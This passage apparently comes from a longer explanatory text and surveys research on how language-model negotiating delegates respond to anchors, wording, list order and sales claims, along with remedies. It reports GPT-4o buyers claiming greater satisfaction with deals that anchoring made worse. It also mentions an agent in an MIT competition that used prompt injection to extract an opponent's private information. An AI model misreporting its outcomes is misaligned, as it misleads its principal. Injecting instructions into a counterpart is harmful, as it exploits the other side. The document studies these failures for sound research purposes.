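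The objection that the choice of procedure decides which solution wins is harder to answer. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* modifies Chun's procedure so that only the egalitarian solution is an equilibrium in every problem. *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) improves the fallback at each stage instead of cutting back demands. One way is to guarantee each side the smaller of the two payoffs it would get under the named solutions. In the example, this raises the fallback to (48, 30). From there, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both select (54, 33), halfway between the original proposals.

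Van Damme's procedure can reasonably be defended as a natural way to settle a conflict, since it cuts back excessive demands and no side can complain about losing deals that give it more than it asked for. A guarantee that neither side gets less than both rules would give it seems just as natural. In *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, Tatur (2024) asks which norm is easiest for a society to sustain. The answer again depends on the assumptions, in this case about technology, and can be the Nash solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution or an equal split of money. A platform that adopts one of these procedures is in effect choosing a rule, so it should tell principals which rule the procedure favours.

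Van Damme's procedure also assumes that both sides apply their solutions to the same option set and fallbacks. If these differ, two delegates can make incompatible demands even when both follow the Nash solution. If the supplier's delegate uses 0 as the value of the buyer's fallback, it demands 60. If the buyer's delegate uses the true value of 10, it demands 35. Meeting both demands would take 130, but only 120 is available. Changing rules would not resolve this dispute, so delegates should compare their option sets and fallbacks before concluding that they disagree about fairness.

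## How language-model negotiators respond to anchors, wording and order

The deal two delegates reach may depend on how the talks begin, even when they agree on the option set, the fallbacks and the rule. It shouldn't, because every rule discussed so far selects a deal from S and d alone. An opening price, a choice of words or the order of a list can therefore matter only by changing a delegate's estimate of S or d. A delegate whose deals change for any other reason isn't following a bargaining rule. This is a more basic failure than violating IIA or scale invariance, because those axioms compare two different descriptions of payoffs, and here the payoffs are identical.

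Several research groups measured such shifts in language models in 2025 and 2026. Developers have since replaced most of the tested models, so the results are better evidence of which kinds of influence can work than of how strongly those influences affect the latest delegates.

### Opening prices

An anchor is a number mentioned early that pulls later judgements towards it. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of language models haggle over 161 items from online classified ads. Each side had a target price. In one condition, the researchers told the seller to open above its target, without saying by how much. In another, they also warned the buyer about this tactic. The table converts their results to a scale on which 0% is the buyer's target and 100% is the seller's.

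| Model on both sides | Average price, no instruction | Seller opens high | Seller opens high, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 56% | 94% | 85% |
| Llama 3 | 41% | 85% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 | 69% | 97% | 83% |

The warning recovered between about a sixth and a half of what the buyers lost.

A high opening price can be evidence that the seller's limit is high, so a buyer who knows nothing else may be right to raise its estimate of that limit a little. A warned buyer has much less reason to do so, but all four models paid more when warned than they did without the anchor. The instruction may also have made the sellers tougher in later rounds, so the buyers' judgement may account for only part of the increase.

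The buyers' reports did not reveal the loss. In one negotiation over a flat, GPT-4o paid $2,150 a month without the anchor and $2,450 with it. It reported more satisfaction with the process and the relationship in the anchored negotiation, perhaps because it had talked the seller down from $2,750. GPT-4o buyers reported higher satisfaction with the anchored deal in 32 of 50 such comparisons. A delegate asked whether it got a good price may therefore report that it did, even when the anchor made it pay more.

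*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, February 2026) varied the opening price directly. In its benchmark, AgoraBench, a seller offered a camera at either $550 or $520. In a third version, the buyer made the first offer. The buyers were older Gemini models from Google.

| Buyer | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
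| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

Each extra dollar on the opening price raised the final price by 42 cents for the first Pro model, 49 cents for the second and 18 cents for Flash. In a simple split, the Nash solution raises the price by 50 cents for each dollar the seller adds to its fallback by lying, if the lie is believed. The two Pro models responded to the opening price almost as strongly. Opening first helped them as buyers, but Flash paid slightly more when it opened.

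Making the first offer hardly mattered in a larger experiment with newer models. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer and a supplier agreed on a quantity and a total payment. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. In the main experiment, each model negotiated with a copy of itself, and buyers got 54.1% of the joint profit when they made the first offer and 52.8% when they did not. Both sides knew the production cost and the retail price, and only the buyer's demand was private, so the other side could learn less from an opening offer than in the camera market.

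An extreme opening may still have helped Gemini 3 Pro. When flagship models from different companies negotiated with each other, it typically began by claiming 82–92% of the joint profit, and it ended with the largest average share in both roles. Liang and Xu did not vary its opening offers, so something else about the model could explain its success.

### Wording and messages

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, tested 82 models in March 2026 with two descriptions of the same vote. Everyone alive chooses A or B. Those who choose A always survive, and those who choose B survive only if at least half of all people choose B. The first description stressed that A is safe and B may be fatal, and the second that everyone survives if a majority chooses B. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first description and 68.8% with the second.

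All the valid answers from 14 Claude models and three models from the French company Mistral were A under the first description and B under the second. The three DeepSeek models changed least, from 25% to 35%.

The comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of wording. The second description leaves the reader to infer that people who choose A always survive. The best choice also depends on how others vote, and a chooser might reasonably expect the second description to lead more people to choose B. Neither point seems large enough to explain a swing of 64 percentage points. But a vote is very different from a negotiation, so the study provides little evidence of how much rewording a contract would change a deal.

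In *LLM Rationalis?* (December 2025), Shah, Agarwal and colleagues found a similar weakness in actual bargaining. Four small OpenAI models negotiated over a house. The seller would accept $225,000 or more, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. Some prompts included details of the house and of recent sales nearby, while others gave only the negotiating positions. The details did not change either limit. When GPT-4.1 mini negotiated without the details, the median price was exactly $225,000 in all six versions of the problem; with them, it was between $230,000 and $233,800. Human pairs given the same limits in an earlier experiment settled at a median of $230,000.

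When two language models negotiate, it is hard to tell which of them caused a bad deal. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) solved this by replacing one side with a program whose behaviour was known exactly. The program first set its price, and a language model then wrote a message to go with it. In some versions, the message hinted at how tough the program was. The hints never affected the price, so an agent could safely ignore them, though a skilled one could learn from them.

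All 13 models tested in May 2026 did worse when the messages contained hints. The loss ranged from 0.9 percentage points of the available gain for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and was statistically significant for nine models. According to Zhang and colleagues, friendly messages led agents to concede too much, and pressure made them behave erratically. The losses are much smaller than those from anchors, but these were much stronger models. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall result of the 13 even though it tied for the largest loss.

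Removing the conversation also changes how agents split the profit, in a direction that depends on the model. When Liang and Xu limited agents to numerical offers, the share of joint profit going to buyers using GPT-5 mini rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, while results for two of the Gemini models shifted in favour of sellers. The possible payoffs were the same in both formats.

The largest collection of negotiations comes from a competition that MIT researchers ran and describe in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). Entrants wrote instructions for an AI negotiator, and the organisers paired these agents in a round-robin tournament. According to MIT's Sloan business school, people from more than 40 countries took part, and the scenarios ranged from simple sales to contracts with several issues. Liang and Xu report 286 entrants and 182,812 negotiations.

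According to Shah and colleagues' summary of the competition, agents that came across as warm reached agreement more often and created more value when the sides could trade one issue against another. 凤凰网 reports that one agent tried to make its opponent reveal private information through prompt injection (hiding instructions in a message), a tactic that no bargaining axiom protects against.

A competition can show which instructions tend to win, but it is less suited to isolating the effect of one sentence or number because entrants changed many things at once. Yale researchers have since compared five leading models in 15,000 simulated negotiations, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). That December report names neither the models nor the winner.

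### List order and sales claims

A delegate often has to choose among written offers before it bargains over any of them. In September 2025, Cherep, Ma and colleagues tested this kind of choice with 17 models in a simulated online shop, in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*. An agent saw two similar products on separate pages and put one in its basket. Thirty people made the same choices for comparison.

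GPT-4.1 Nano was about 90 percentage points more likely to choose a product if it viewed that product first. For people the difference was 4 points, which was not statistically significant. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead favoured the product it viewed second, by 35 points. The products differed in price and rating, so in these two models the order overrode differences that a buyer would care about.

In other models, order mainly broke ties. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no significant order effect when the products differed, but favoured the second one by 47 points when Cherep and colleagues made the prices and ratings equal. A shopper loses nothing when order decides between equally good products. In a negotiation, however, two contracts can tie under the delegate's rule and still differ greatly for its principal. Contracts worth (40, 60) and (60, 40) have the same Nash product, so if the delegate picks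 whichever comes second, the side that writes the list can raise its payoff from 40 to 60 by putting its preferred contract second.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured such influences in money. They started with two closely matched products at the same price, added a sentence to one of them, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. That increase measures how much more the model will pay because of the sentence. The audit covers seven models and 113,472 trials. The table gives results for headphones from five of the models.

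| Model | "Best-selling model" claim | Expert recommendation | Favourable wording of the return rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 19.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.4% | 8.4% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.8% | 1.6% | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku | 9.8% | 4.0% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.4% | 14.0% | 0% |

Counting how often a model chooses a product can hide how strongly wording affects the choice. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose a product with a best-seller claim every time, but it also almost always chose a product with an extra neutral sentence. The neutral sentence lost its effect once the product cost 2% more.

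The first two columns do not necessarily show a bias, because a product that experts recommend may be better, and a model that takes this into account is updating its estimate of the product's value. But the seller writes the sentence, so a false claim can make the delegate overvalue an option.

The last column is closer to a pure wording effect. GPT-4o would pay 22% more for a product described as kept by nine out of ten buyers than for one described as returned by one out of ten, although the two descriptions are equivalent. It made no difference whether a figure appeared as a percentage or a fraction, or which scale a rating used. The rating result resembles scale invariance, but it concerns the scale used to describe a product's quality, not the unit of either side's utility.

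A low figure in the table can also mean that a model is very sensitive to price. Claude Sonnet often preferred the recommended product when prices were equal, but dropped it as soon as it cost slightly more. This still protects the principal well, because it limits how much a persuasive sentence can cost her. Buecheler and colleagues measured the value of list position in price terms too. Being first was worth at most 3.2% for the models that paid close attention to price, 14% for GPT-4o mini, and more than 80% for two small models that largely ignored price.

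The two studies show that irrelevant features of a list can sway AI shoppers, but not that adding an unattractive option, or decoy, would do so. Almost all the choices were between two products, and a decoy has to be a third.

### Evidence on the axioms themselves

Individual rationality is the axiom with the most direct evidence. Liang and Xu told every agent to reject contracts that would lose it money, since either side could get zero by walking away. The three flagship models never accepted such a contract when they negotiated with copies of themselves. Money-losing contracts occurred in 0.6% of negotiations involving the three mid-range models and 19.2% of those involving the three weakest.

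Two of those three models made nearly all the loss-making deals. GPT-4o mini reached one in 36.2% of its negotiations and Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0%, compared with 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The other two are also older, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of age. In about four-fifths of the loss-making deals, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from selling the goods.

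GPT-4o mini did much better in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where a third of the negotiations had no price that both sides could accept. It never made a deal in these cases, and neither did 11 of the other 12 models. The last, Qwen3.6-Plus, made one in 600 attempts. These agents only had to compare a price with a limit they had been given, whereas the buyers in the supply-chain experiment had to work out their expected profit under uncertain demand. The weaker models seem to have had more trouble with this calculation than with refusing a contract they knew was worse than no deal.

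Stating a limit does not always stop an agent from overspending, however. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually sold for $1,000. The agent bought it for $900, apparently treating the discount as a success.

The house negotiations are relevant to disagreement-point monotonicity, under which a better fallback should never hurt a side. Shah and colleagues gave the seller either a strong alternative and plenty of time or a weak alternative and little time. With the house details included, the median price for GPT-4.1 mini was $232,500 in both cases. For o4-mini, it was lower when the seller was strong ($226,300) than when the seller was weak ($235,000). Both changes should have helped the strong seller, so varying them together does not explain the lower price. But the prompts kept the lowest acceptable price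 at $225,000 throughout, so it is unclear how much the fallback changed.

The efficiency results depend on what the agents know. The flagship models in the supply-chain experiment achieved 98.9% of the largest possible joint profit, and the weakest group 91.0%. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a harder problem, a chip-trading game much like the one in *Choose Your Agent*. Language models reached up to 62% of the maximum and people 59% in one version of the game, while agents programmed to update their beliefs reached 74–80% across the versions. GPT-4o and people got similar totals, but GPT-4o made generous offers that other copies usually accepted, while people made offers that looked fairer but were refused more often. A generous delegate may do worse against a counterpart that is not generous in return.

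Symmetry is harder to assess. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself in the supply-chain experiment, Qwen3-Max buyers got 91% of the joint profit and GPT-5.2 buyers got 38%. A symmetric rule need not split the profit equally here, because only the buyer knew the demand and the two sides often had different costs of delay. But both models faced the same problems, so whatever split a symmetric rule prescribes, at least one model was far from it. The results also complicate Project Deal's finding that people with the stronger Claude model got better prices. Liang and Xu likewise found that the stronger model took more within OpenAI's family, but Qwen3-Max was a weak seller against flagships from other companies.

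None of these experiments tests IIA, scale invariance or either monotonicity axiom on pairs of language models. The studies of anchors and wording hold the payoffs fixed, but testing these axioms requires changing them in specific ways. Researchers could start with the lists of contracts that Galeotti and colleagues gave to human pairs. They could have the same two models negotiate over (40, 60) and (60, 40), then add (80, 20) to test IIA, or double one side's points to test scale invariance. They would need to shuffle the lists and repeat each negotiation many times, or an order effect could look like a decoy effect.

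### Attempts to reduce these effects

More reasoning helps against anchors, mainly when combined with a warning. Takenami and colleagues tested two reasoning models as the buyer, OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ. Without a warning, o1 lost about as much to a high opening price as GPT-4o did. A warning halved o1's loss but reduced GPT-4o's by only about a sixth. QwQ lost roughly a third less than Qwen2.5, the model it derives from, and a warning eliminated its loss. In another negotiation over the flat, where the seller opened at $2,850 and the buyer had been told about the tactic, GPT-4o paid $2,400 and o1 paid $1,950.

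Reasoning does not fully protect models from the hints in messages. Even at the highest reasoning setting available, the hints cost Zhang and colleagues' models money. Telling each agent after every round exactly what it should believe about the other side did not help much either. Claude Opus 4.7 closed only 1% of the gap between its result and the best achievable one, and GPT-4o mini did worse than before. A public reference price helped more. In a version based on Amazon products and their past prices, the hints did less damage to all 11 models tested.

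A clear statement of what the user wants can nearly eliminate the effect of sales claims on AI shoppers. When Cherep and colleagues told six models that the user did not trust expert recommendations, the models largely stopped responding to them. But the models treated such preferences as all-or-nothing. When told that the user valued expert recommendations, they followed them almost regardless of price. Someone who mentions in passing that she is on a tight budget could therefore end up with the cheapest option, however bad it is. This is a serious problem for a negotiator, which has to know how much of one thing its principal would give up for another.

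Changing the format of a decision can improve a model's choices more than asking it to think harder. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (September 2026) tested this in *Engineering Simplicity* with auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you, whatever the others do. When models had to name a bid for items worth up to $49, Google's Gemma 3 bid $5.30 too little on average and GPT-4o $3.30 too little. When the price rose step by step and the models only had to say whether to stay in, the errors fell to $0.30 and $0.50.

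Laying out the possible payoffs also roughly halved the errors, whereas prompting models to form beliefs about their opponents made decisions worse overall. These findings may only partly carry over to bargaining, which has no strategy that is best against every opponent. They still suggest asking a delegate simple questions with definite answers, such as whether an offer beats the fallback, instead of asking it to judge the whole negotiation. The benefit will probably be smaller for the strongest models, which already bid close to the best strategy.

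Zhu, Shah and Parkes also compared the models' bids with their written plans. The changes that improved the bids did not make the plans show more understanding, and some prompts changed the plans without improving the bids. A developer should therefore judge a remedy by the deals it produces.

Anchors can also affect how success is measured. Oh and colleagues gave models feedback from a score that combines the buyer's saving, how far the price fell from the seller's opening offer, and how well the product matched what the buyer wanted. They report that this feedback improved the models' bargaining, but the second part of the score depends on the anchor. If a camera costs the seller $400 and the buyer pays $450, the buyer scores higher when the seller opened at $550 than at $520, because the price fell by 67% of the distance from the opening offer to the seller's cost rather than 58%.

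Some safeguards work without changing the model's judgement. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check, which would stop a weak model from signing a loss-making contract. A delegate can also compare offers in both orders and, if its choice changes, ask its principal to decide. Averaging the results from the two orders is not enough, because a model that always picks the first offer would appear indifferent between the offers.

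A stronger safeguard is to let the language model handle the conversation and have ordinary code apply the bargaining rule. An anchor or a friendly message could then affect the target only through the numbers the model passes to the code, for instance if a high opening price raises the model's estimate of the seller's fallback. The developer can check for this by changing only the opening price and seeing whether the estimates move more than the evidence justifies.
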